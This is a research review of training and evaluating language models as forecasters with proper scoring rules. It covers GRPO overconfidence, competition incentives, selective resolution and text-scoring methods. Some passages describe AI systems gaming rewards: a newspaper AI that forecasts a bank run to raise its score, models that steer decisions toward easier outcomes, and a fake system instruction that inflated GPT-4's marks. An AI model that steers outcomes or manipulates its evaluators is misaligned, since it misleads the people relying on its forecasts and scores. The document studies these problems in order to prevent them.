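| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.54 |

With the division, both models ended up with worse Brier scores than the untrained model's 0.731. Under the Brier reward, unreadable answers, which get the worst possible score, account for about half of the difference. There were 121 among 3,188 with the division and 3 without. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still worsened the scores, mainly by damaging calibration, because the reports became too extreme.

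Turtel and colleagues saw the same pattern in their smaller model. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% fell in those ranges.

Accuracy hardly changed in the experiments by Bereket and Leskovec or in those by Ye and colleagues, because pushing a 70% forecast to 99% leaves it on the same side of 50%. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

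The fix is to keep subtracting the group's average and leave out the division. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average shrinks the expected update, by one sixteenth in their groups of sixteen, without changing its direction. Turtel and colleagues note that updates without the division are more sensitive to unusually large rewards and losses. The Brier reward limits this risk because it never goes below −1.

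### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

Even an unbiased update is noisy when each question has a single outcome. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) studies this problem in American football. The model states the probability that the team with the ball will win from a given point in a game, and the natural reward is the Brier reward for the final result.

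This reward made calibration worse, and Singh and colleagues give two reasons. First, the result of one game is weak evidence of the probability at any point in it. A team with a 70% chance of winning still loses three games in ten, and each loss pushes the model towards a lower number. Second, the update changes the reasoning as well as the number, and rewarding the final probability made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

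To reduce the noise, they replaced the result with teams' win rate in similar situations in past games. If 100 independent games match the current situation and the true chance is 70%, the win rate is typically within about five percentage points of it, while a single result is always 30 or 70 points away.

They protected the reasoning from the update in two ways. One version of the model gave a probability without reasoning. The other still reasoned, but the update applied only to the number. In the second version, the reasoning stayed coherent and the forecast followed from it.

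The direct version, with 7 billion parameters, became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model not trained for the task. But its Brier score was no better than that model's or that of a simple statistical table. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that the two models and the table lacked.

The table's equal performance points to a limit of the method. A model rewarded for matching a past win rate does best by reporting its estimate of that rate, even when it has relevant information that the rate leaves out. If the star quarterback has just left the game injured, the honest probability may be far below the historical rate, but reporting it would lower the reward. The developer also has to decide which situations count as similar. Narrow groups contain few games, so their win rates are noisy, and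 broad groups combine situations with different chances of winning.

Most forecasting questions have no large set of near-identical past cases, but a market price can serve as the training target instead. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models to match the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, with an average log score of −0.42 against −0.62. Training on prices has the same limit as training on win rates.

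### Does the noise average out?

Levy also provides the most direct evidence that outcome noise is a serious obstacle. In one experiment, Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One reward used the true answer. Another treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a single random outcome, so an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The model got about 75% of the problems right when trained on true answers, about 65% when trained on random outcomes, and about 67.5% when rewarded only for using the right format. Training on random outcomes was therefore worse than giving the model no information about the answers. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up predicting 50% for every question.

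Levy has since added a note that these experiments kept GRPO's division, which weakens the results. The division would push an answer of 60 towards 100 and an answer of 40 towards 0, so it could explain why the random outcomes did harm. It doesn't easily explain the forecasts of 50%, since it pushes reports away from the middle. Those models may have learned little because there was too much noise for the amount of training, as Levy suggests, or because the Wikipedia articles they could read had too little useful information.

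Without the division, the average update moves a report q towards the honest probability p. The update is proportional to 1 − q if the event happens and to −q if it does not, so its average is proportional to p − q and its standard deviation to √(p(1 − p)). The average becomes more precise with more questions, and the derivation above shows how many a developer needs.

For events with a 70% chance, the average push reaches twice its standard error after the following numbers of independent questions.

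| Model reports | Error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 21 |
| 75% | 5 points | 336 |
| 71% | 1 point | 8,400 |

Smaller errors therefore take more questions to correct. The 336 questions are about a quarter of the 1,340 needed to detect the same error from the loss in average reward, so training can begin to correct a misreport well before an evaluator could confirm it from the scores.

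The experiments without the division support this view. Bereket and Leskovec's simulated model saw one random outcome per question and still became almost perfectly calibrated, and Turtel and colleagues' model improved on real events. In the simulation, however, an average of 500 questions shared each true probability. Real events are more varied, and the calculation counts only questions on which the model makes the same error. All the questions count if the model is overconfident about everything, but if it is overconfident only about coalition talks, the training set may contain just a handful that count.

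Extra forecasts of the same event don't help as much as extra events, because those forecasts share an outcome. Singh and colleagues may have faced a severe form of this problem, because a football game has many plays but only one result.

Training on more events therefore seems to reduce the harm from noise, at least to the stated probability. The effect of noise on the reasoning is less clear. Bereket and Leskovec caution that calibrated predictions don't necessarily come from rigorous reasoning about uncertainty, and both Singh and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues found that training damaged the text. But Ye and colleagues trained their model on every word it generated, including its reasoning and searches, and it became better at both finding evidence and reporting probabilities. Their model was about fifteen times the size of the football model and trained on far more varied events,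 and either difference might explain why it did better.

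## Conditions under which a proper rule stops rewarding honest reports

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which undoes a proper rule's guarantee of honesty. The guarantee can also fail when the training algorithm is sound, because it assumes that the forecaster gains by raising its average score and that its forecasts do not affect the event. It does not ensure that the forecaster did any research, and it can break down when some questions are never scored.

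### Prizes for the highest score

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has probability 0.6, and a prize goes to whoever gets the better Brier score. If both report 60%, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 60%. The change lowers their expected Brier reward by only 0.0001.

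The incentive to misreport is stronger when the forecasters disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9. An honest report wins only if the event does not happen, which has a 20% chance by the forecaster's own estimate. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises the chance of winning to 80%, because the forecaster then wins if the event happens.

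*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, so well-calibrated people can look overconfident. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

Contestants do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict the US college basketball tournament. He modelled both the games and the entries competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

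Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed formula for picking the winner can make honesty the only best strategy in every case. There are infinitely many possible reports but only a finite number of possible winners, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

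1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores).

In the first example, an honest report of 60% now wins 50% of the time, and a report of 61% wins 49.995% of the time. Subtracting the others' scores doesn't change which report is best, because a forecaster's own report can't affect those scores. The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), and GRPO does much the same when it subtracts the group's average. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would no longer reward honest reports, because the total depends on the outcome. For example, if both forecasters believe 70% and one reports 69%, that forecaster's chance of winning rises to 50.08%.

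A lottery on one event often picks the worse forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore run a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that standard online learning algorithms, which update weights on the forecasters as results come in, already elicit nearly truthful reports. The number of events these algorithms need to find a nearly best forecaster grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasters.

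### Choosing the best-scoring model

Developers run similar contests when they keep the training checkpoint, prompt or model with the best score on a test set. This selection can favour exaggerated probabilities even without any intent to win.

Suppose three checkpoints forecast ten independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always assigns each event 60%, one 70% and one 80%. The 70% checkpoint has the best expected Brier score, but it comes first only 27% of the time, when exactly seven events happen. The 80% checkpoint comes first 38% of the time and the 60% checkpoint 35%. With 100 events the honest checkpoint comes first about two thirds of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does.

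Adding questions doesn't help if their outcomes share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts American politics from a date before the 2024 election, when many of the answers depend on who wins. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

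In their simplified version, a hidden fair coin decides whether every event has a two-thirds or a one-third chance. The table gives the average log reward per question.

| Report on every question | If the hidden coin favours "yes" | If it favours "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but over many questions one of the gamblers will almost certainly beat it. A developer who tests many models and keeps the top scorer is therefore likely to pick a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with new forecast dates each time, so that one election cannot decide every result. They are unsure whether current models gamble like this, since it requires consistent answers across questions and models are often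 inconsistent.

Selection can also happen during training. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a developer samples five forecasts of it: 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The developer then trains the model to imitate only the best-scoring forecast, which is 90% if the event happens and 50% if it does not. The imitated forecasts average 78%, although the five samples average the honest 70%. Weighting every sample by its score minus the group's average score avoids this bias.

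### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event. Let p(q) be the event's probability once the forecaster has reported q. The expected Brier reward is then

−(q − p(q))² − p(q)(1 − p(q)).

The second term is ordinarily a fixed penalty for uncertainty. Here the report can reduce it by moving the event's probability towards 0% or 100%, so a forecaster can get a better score by accepting some inaccuracy.

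Suppose that an event would have a 60% chance of happening if the forecaster reported 60%, so that report would be honest. Suppose also that each percentage point added to the report raises the event's probability by a fixed fraction of a point.

| Rise in the event's probability per extra point | Most profitable report | Event's probability after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% |
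| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the honest report has an expected reward of −0.24, compared with −0.20 for the claim of certainty. Until the report reaches 0% or 100%, its error equals the fraction in the first column times its distance from 50%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In the paper's example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, because readers' reactions would produce exactly that probability. But the forecaster maximizes its expected Brier reward by reporting 100%, which helps to cause the run. That report raises the chance of a run to about 95% and has an expected reward of −0.05, compared with −0.09 for an accurate 10%.

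Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the report with the highest expected score is almost never exactly honest if the forecast's influence on the outcome varies in a reasonably random way. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and linear influence, the distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10. These cases allow much more influence than most forecasts have, so the figure doesn't estimate the error in practice.

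For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as desired, but its penalties become very uneven. It may penalize a misreport near 67% exponentially more than the same misreport near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A simpler repair during training is to hold the outcome fixed while comparing reports. Past events meet this condition automatically, since a new forecast cannot change them. GRPO also meets it on live questions if all the sampled reports face the same outcome, because no report then gets extra credit for making the event predictable. A method that published one forecast per question and compared its reward with a general average could give that credit. Holding the outcome fixed moves the model towards honest reports, but if several reports would be honest, as in the bank example, the starting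 point may determine which one it reaches.

Training only on historical data protects the training signal but does not determine how the model behaves afterwards. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) suggests that such a model might still steer events once its forecasts can affect them. A model that searches among possible reports for the one with the highest expected score could do the same. Hudson also lists selection by methods other than gradient descent, such as keeping the most successful of many models, as a way this behaviour could arise. There is no evidence yet that language models trained to forecast behave in any of these ways.

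*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that related feedback arises when a model helps produce the data used to train its later versions.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Some events have no honest forecast because announcing any forecast would make it wrong. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%. Suppose also that distancing always prevents the outbreak, and that the outbreak always happens without it. A forecast above 50% then makes the true chance zero, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%.

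*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this case to show why conditional forecasts are useful. The forecaster can truthfully say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements hold whatever officials decide, provided the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision.

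Conditional forecasts create an incentive to lie when they are used to choose between actions. Suppose a company wants a product to succeed and can choose between two plans, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company picks the first plan and the expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first plan only 20%, the company picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected reward rises to about −0.19. The company never tries the first plan, so the false forecast is never tested.

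Hudson fixes this by giving each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Choosing an easier plan raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains no advantage by steering the choice. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring makes it optimal to report honestly on the best plan when the decision-maker always picks that plan. The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information.

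Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training signal to include each forecast's effect on the decision. Under an ordinary score, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decisions stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and decisions both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed most of the steering from networks that had already learned to steer decisions.

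Boeken and colleagues suggest another fix for cases where one forecast covers several outcomes, such as a published risk that applies to many patients. The evaluator can estimate how much of the score comes from unavoidable uncertainty and remove it, leaving only the forecaster's error. The method requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election.

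### Paying for research

A forecaster can report its belief honestly without having tried to learn anything. In the earlier example, reading the news moved a forecaster from a 40% base rate to either 70% or 10% and raised its expected Brier reward by 0.09. If the effort of research outweighs that gain, the best strategy is to skip the research and honestly report 40%.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies how much research different proper rules encourage. In its model, an expert must forecast tomorrow's toss of a biased coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The expert can toss the coin as many times as they like today, at a fixed cost per toss.

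Under the Brier reward, the first practice toss raises the expected reward by 0.028 and the second by 0.014. A third adds at most 0.010. If each toss carries a penalty of 0.012, the expert stops after two and gives an honest but imprecise report of 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the number of heads.

To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues rescale them so that an expert who does no research expects zero and one who knows the coin's bias exactly expects 1 on average. They then prove that when tosses are cheap, the expert's average error is approximately

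0.95 × I × c^(1/4),

where c is the cost of a toss and I is a number that depends on the rule. Their formula gives an I of 0.260 for the log reward, 0.279 for the Brier reward and 0.296 for the spherical reward. The best possible rule reaches 0.253. The log reward therefore leaves about 7% less error than the Brier reward, and only about 3% more than the best rule.

Larger rewards also reduce the error, but with steeply diminishing returns. The error depends on the fourth root of the cost, so halving the error requires rewards sixteen times as large. This is because the value of another toss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number already made.

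A different rule is best when the forecaster only chooses whether to do one piece of research. In the interest-rate example, one possible rule depends only on whether the report is above or below the 40% base rate. A report above 40% scores 1 if the bank cuts rates, a report below 40% scores two thirds if it does not, and the score is otherwise zero. A forecaster who does no research has an expected score of 0.40 whether they report above or below 40%. One who reads the news has an expected score of 0.70 half the time and 0.60 the other half, an average of 0.65.

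Under this rule, doing the research raises the expected reward by 0.25, compared with 0.09 under the Brier reward, though both rules' rewards span a range of 1. No proper rule with that range gives a larger gain in this example. But the rule is not strictly proper, because it only rewards reporting the correct side of 40%, not the exact belief. Combining 90% of it with 10% of the Brier reward restores a unique best report, and the gain from research is still 0.234.

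Doing research lowers a language model's reward only if the developer penalises it, for example through penalties for long responses or extra searches. A penalty of 0.10 for the search above would train the model to report the base rate, and its calibration would look excellent. Developers who add such penalties should therefore compare them with the expected gain from the information and check discrimination as well as calibration.

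### What people do when they see the incentives

People may not report honestly even when honesty is their best strategy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a rule that uses the Brier score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the score affects the chance of winning and not the size of the prize, honesty remains optimal for people who dislike financial risk, as long as they want the best overall chance of winning.

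Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, and then had to report that probability. The researchers knew what an honest report would be. A student who reported a probability q of red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The table shows the options for a student who knew that red had an 80% chance.

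| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Each treatment had three sessions of ten rounds, with a target of 20 students per session. In the main treatment, students learned that honest reporting maximised their chance of winning and saw what that chance would be for every report they considered. Many reported false probabilities, mostly too close to 50%. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports an error rate above 40% with transparent information and says that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

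False reports were substantially rarer and showed no systematic bias when students did not have the numerical information. Another group saw their chances only at the end of each round, and their rate of false reports started at this lower level and rose to that of the fully informed group. A calculator that combined the two chances into one removed the pull towards 50%, but false reports remained common. Most students also failed to choose the best pair of chances when the researchers offered the pairs directly, without asking for a belief, so the incentives themselves drew people towards the centre.

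*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms this bias. This supports the calculations but does not show that new participants would behave the same way. The results favour withholding the numerical details in experiments with people.

The students' bias in this study gives little reason to expect the same bias from training on a Brier reward. The students misread a table or chose a safer-looking pair of chances, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model according to the rewards it receives, whether or not the model can explain the rule. But a Brier reward also penalizes small misreports only weakly. Being ten points off lowered the students' chance of winning by only one percentage point, and in training, a modest competing reward for cautious language or numbers could outweigh the penalty.

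The study is more relevant when a developer describes the scoring rule in a prompt, because the model might imitate the hedging in human writing or miscalculate as the students did. Moon's experiments, in which models barely responded to announced confidence thresholds, also suggest that explaining an incentive is a poor substitute for training on it. A developer can test the effect of an explanation by comparing forecasts made with and without it.

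### Questions that resolve selectively

A scoring rule can score reports only on questions with recorded answers. If the answer affects whether it is recorded, the report with the highest expected score is no longer the honest one.

Suppose a yes outcome enters the training data with probability a and a no outcome with probability b. Unresolved questions give no reward. A model with belief p then does best under a strictly proper rule by reporting

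pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

For example, Han and colleagues' daily forecasting system leaves out questions whose outcomes it cannot retrieve. Suppose it could confirm every event that happened but only half of those that didn't. A model that gave an event a 30% chance would then get its best expected score by reporting 46%, the frequency it should expect among the questions that remain.

Questions that can resolve early only as yes, like the earlier one about a minister's resignation, are the extreme case. For "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset of questions resolved by early 2024, b is zero and the best report is 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved by the collection date.

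Questions written from news articles have a similar bias because the news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a model can guess from the question alone that the answer is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from that dataset and gave it no articles. It answered up to 80% of later four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still scored 55%.

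The main fix is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, as Turtel and colleagues did with their test questions. Doing this in training excludes many long-range questions, so the model gets less practice at them. For questions written from news, developers can add similar versions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that this still leaves many unnaturally specific questions.

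Recorded answers can also be wrong. If a fraction e of them are reversed at random, the best report for a model with belief p is e + (1 − 2e)p. With 2% errors, a model that is 99% confident should report about 97%, while one that is 50% confident should still report 50%. Paleka and colleagues show that when there are such errors, moving extreme forecasts away from 0% and 100% improves the average score under the log reward. If the error rate is known and the same for all questions, a developer can recover the belief by subtracting e from the report and dividing by 1 − 2e. If errors are more common on some topics than on others, the developer has to check the recorded answers, starting with those that contradict very confident forecasts.

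## Scoring uncertain claims in prose

A language model can express uncertainty without giving a number, as in "the treatment probably helps, but the trials disagree". A scoring rule can't evaluate that sentence directly, because scoring requires a probability and an outcome. Developers can instead compare the text's claims with those in a trusted reference text, score a forecast that someone makes after reading the text, or train the model to attach a number to every sentence it writes.

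### Turning a text into claims

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, developed a proper scoring method for text and tested it on peer grading, in which students review one another's homework. An instructor also reviews each submission, and this review serves as the reference. The method, ElicitationGPT, has five steps:

1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case of the induction is correct".
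2. The model decides whether each of those reviews agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not mention it. The share of reviews that agree is the point's base rate. An instructor's silence counts as agreement, since it suggests that there was nothing to criticise.
3. The model reads a student's review in the same way.
4. A program turns the student's positions into probabilities. Agreement becomes 100%, disagreement becomes 0%, and silence becomes the base rate.
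5. The program scores each probability against the instructor's review of the same submission, using a proper rule, and combines the scores, for example by averaging them.

Treating silence on a point as the base rate gives a student who says nothing the same score as one who knows only how often the point holds. This relies on Wu and Hartline's "know-it-or-not" assumption that, on each point, the student either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the base rate.

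The method scores answers against a reference text instead of an outcome, so it can score answers to questions that never resolve. But the best strategy is then to predict the reference text. A student who believes the instructor has missed an error lowers their expected score by reporting it. A rubric criterion based on an expert's estimate has the same weakness.

### A claim that holds 80% of the time

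Suppose the instructor finds the base case correct in 80% of submissions. An ordinary checklist might give one point for a comment that agrees with the instructor and zero for a comment that disagrees or for no comment. A student who hasn't opened the homework can write "the base case is correct" and earn 0.8 points on average.

The table compares this checklist with a proper rule. The payoffs follow the definition in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the method.

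| Student's review | Checklist, average without reading | Proper rule, base case correct | Proper rule, base case wrong | Proper rule, average without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is wrong | 0.2 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the proper rule, a student who hasn't read the homework has an expected score of 0.5, whatever they write in the review. A student who has read it scores 0.625 for confirming a correct base case and 1 for catching a wrong one, which is less common. Their average is 0.7, so reading the homework raises the expected score by 0.2.

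The rule is a version of the threshold bet described earlier, with the threshold at the base rate. It is called V-shaped because an honest student's expected score, plotted against belief, forms a V with its lowest point at the base rate. Ordinary rubrics create an incentive to pad with plausible comments. This rule removes that incentive because an uninformed claim has the same expected score as silence.

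The know-it-or-not assumption matters because the V-shaped rule can reward a dishonest answer from a student who is only partly sure. Suppose a student has skimmed the proof and thinks the base case is 70% likely to be correct. Saying that it is correct has an expected score of 0.44, silence has 0.50, and saying that it is wrong has 0.56. The student does best by denying something they think is probably true, because the best answer depends only on whether their belief is above or below 80%. Writing "probably correct" also has an expected score of 0.44, because the prompt that Lu and colleagues use tells the model to count even partial support as agreement.

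The Brier reward handles partial beliefs better. With the same three readings, silence is the best choice for any belief between 40% and 90%, because the base rate is then the closest available probability. A more direct fix is to have the language model convert "probably correct" into a probability such as 70%. Lu and colleagues mention this but don't use it, because the reviews in their data either took a definite position or gave no information.

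### What the reading model has to get right

Wu and Hartline prove that their method is proper if the language model reads every text perfectly and the know-it-or-not assumption holds. Under these conditions, even if the model picks trivial points, the student does best by reporting honestly on them, although the score is then a poor measure of the review's quality.

Lu and colleagues give a weaker condition that allows the model to misread the student's position on any point, as long as it does so less than half the time. They still require the model to read the instructor's reviews correctly, which they consider reasonable because instructors usually state their opinions clearly.

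This condition is sufficient for the V-shaped rule. If the model misreads 10% of assertions as denials, a student who knows that the base case is correct still expects 0.6 for saying so and 0.5 for silence. The condition appears too weak for some other proper rules. Under the Brier reward, when the base case is correct, an assertion misread as a denial loses a full point and silence loses only 0.04, so the student would do better to stay silent if the chance of such a misreading exceeded 4%.

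A student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than by saying "I don't know", even if the model misreads text and the student writes something designed to confuse it. However the model interprets that text, it produces a fixed set of positions. The student doesn't know which of the instructor's reviews will be the reference, and the base rates come from those same reviews, so no fixed set of positions beats the base rates on average.

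Asking a language model for an overall mark provides no such protection. Wu and Hartline had GPT-4 compare each student's review with the instructor's and give a mark. They then added a fake system instruction to the student's review, requesting a slightly higher mark. The average mark rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

### How the scores compare with instructors' marks

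Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 reviews by 59 students in three university courses. They ranked the students in each course by average score and compared this ranking with rankings by the instructor's marks for the reviews and by overall course grades. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Course | Students | GPT-4's mark and instructor's marks | ElicitationGPT and instructor's marks | GPT-4's mark and course grades | ElicitationGPT and course grades |
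|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

GPT-4's direct marks agreed better with the instructor's marks in the two algorithms courses, but ElicitationGPT's scores agreed better with course grades in all three. Its scores also predicted course grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did (0.47 to 0.55). Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that the instructor's marks are noisy.

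These correlations are imprecise because there were so few students. The table also shows the most consistent of four versions of the method, which scores only the two topics with the most points. This filter excludes comments that are easy to make, such as remarks on a submission's length. Without it, the correlation with the instructor's marks in the second algorithms course was only 0.32.

The quality of the reading model mattered even more. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlation with the instructor's marks fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in the first algorithms course and to 0.11 in the second, mainly because GPT-3.5 summarised the reviews poorly.

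### Fitting a proper rule to a teacher's marks

Many scoring rules are proper, and the V-shaped one may not be close to how a teacher would mark. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the proper rule that best matches a set of existing marks.

Each point on the list has six adjustable payoffs, one for each combination of the student's position (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth. When the student knows the truth, stating it must earn at least as much as any other position, and when the student knows only the base rate, silence must earn at least as much on average as taking a side. Within these limits, the program sets the payoffs to minimise the squared difference between the total score and the teacher's mark. The problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best solution.

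Lu and colleagues applied the method to reviews from the two algorithms courses, with Gemini 2.5 models as readers. They fitted one set of rules to the instructor's marks and another to marks from a language-model judge.

| Scoring method | Squared error, instructor | Correlation, instructor | Squared error, judge | Correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper rule | 1.73 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
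| Same mark for every review | 3.74 | – | 4.14 | – |
| Average of V-shaped rules | 9.54 | 0.29 | 7.05 | 0.33 |

The marks run from 0 to 10. The V-shaped rules have a larger error than always giving the same mark, partly because nobody adjusted them to the teacher's scale, so the correlations are a fairer comparison.

The fitted payoffs also show what the instructor valued. In one assignment, the score depended strongly on a student's comments about whether the logic and answers were correct, and hardly at all on their comments about clarity.

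These results probably overstate how well the fitted rules would match new marks. The courses had about 23 reviews per assignment, and the prompt specified 10 to 12 points, so a rule has 60 to 72 payoffs. The two conditions restrict the payoffs, but a rule with this many can still fit noise in the data, and Lu and colleagues describe no test on held-out reviews.

The approach is still useful because it can turn a judge's marks, which a student might game, into a reward that they can't game by guessing. Neither paper used its scores to train a language model.

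### Rewriting texts to raise their scores

A score can match human ratings on ordinary texts and still be easy to inflate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for both properties in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Each method scored a text by comparing it with a reference.

Texts were made worse in six ways, each of which should lower a good score. A text was replaced with a response to another task, cut by deleting every other sentence, cut the same way and then filled in by a language model, rewritten from only an abstract or a headline, compressed to about a tenth of its length, or given the opposite verdict.

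Six other changes added no real information, so the score should not rise. The researchers rephrased the text, added fixed filler sentences, made its opinions more positive or more negative, made its claims as strong as possible, or made them noncommittal, for example by changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit".

One study compared language-model judges with measures of shared information, which estimate how much a text reveals specifically about its own reference. In theory, rewriting a text without learning anything new about the task can't increase the shared information, but the measures are estimates and can be wrong.

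The measure that did best uses a language model to split the reference into separate statements and mark which ones the text supports. The model does the same with references from other tasks, and the score is the share supported in the text's own reference minus the share supported in the others. For example, a review that supports six of the ten statements in its own reference and two of ten in unrelated ones scores 0.4. Adding a generic remark such as "the writing could be clearer" might raise both counts by one, which leaves the score unchanged.

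The table shows each method's rank correlations with human ratings on the four datasets that had them, how often it failed to penalise a worse text, and how often an uninformative change raised its score. Xu and colleagues counted only statistically significant changes.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people | Worse texts not penalised (of 37 tests) | Score inflated (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
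| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Shared information, word by word | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Shared information, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Shared information, by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with people but were much easier to manipulate. The scoring formula seems to matter more than the model that applies it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inflated scores in 20 of the 30 tests when used as a judge, but none of the changes inflated the statement-by-statement measure, which uses the same model.

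Noncommittal rewording raised the judges' scores in all 20 tests that included it, but making claims as strong as possible also raised scores in 19 of 20 tests, and plain rephrasing did so in 22 of 28. Filler raised scores in only 7 of 28. On one set of peer reviews, noncommittal rewording raised GPT-5-mini's scores by 0.12 standard deviations, exaggeration by 0.11 and rephrasing by 0.09. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the polish that a language model adds when it rewrites a text, rather than from the change in confidence. The judges' scores largely failed to reflect that change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model to state its confidence honestly.

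Judges also rewarded plausible answers that were based on very little information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored medical answers written without the original content 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. The shared-information measures often failed to penalise such answers but never significantly rewarded them.

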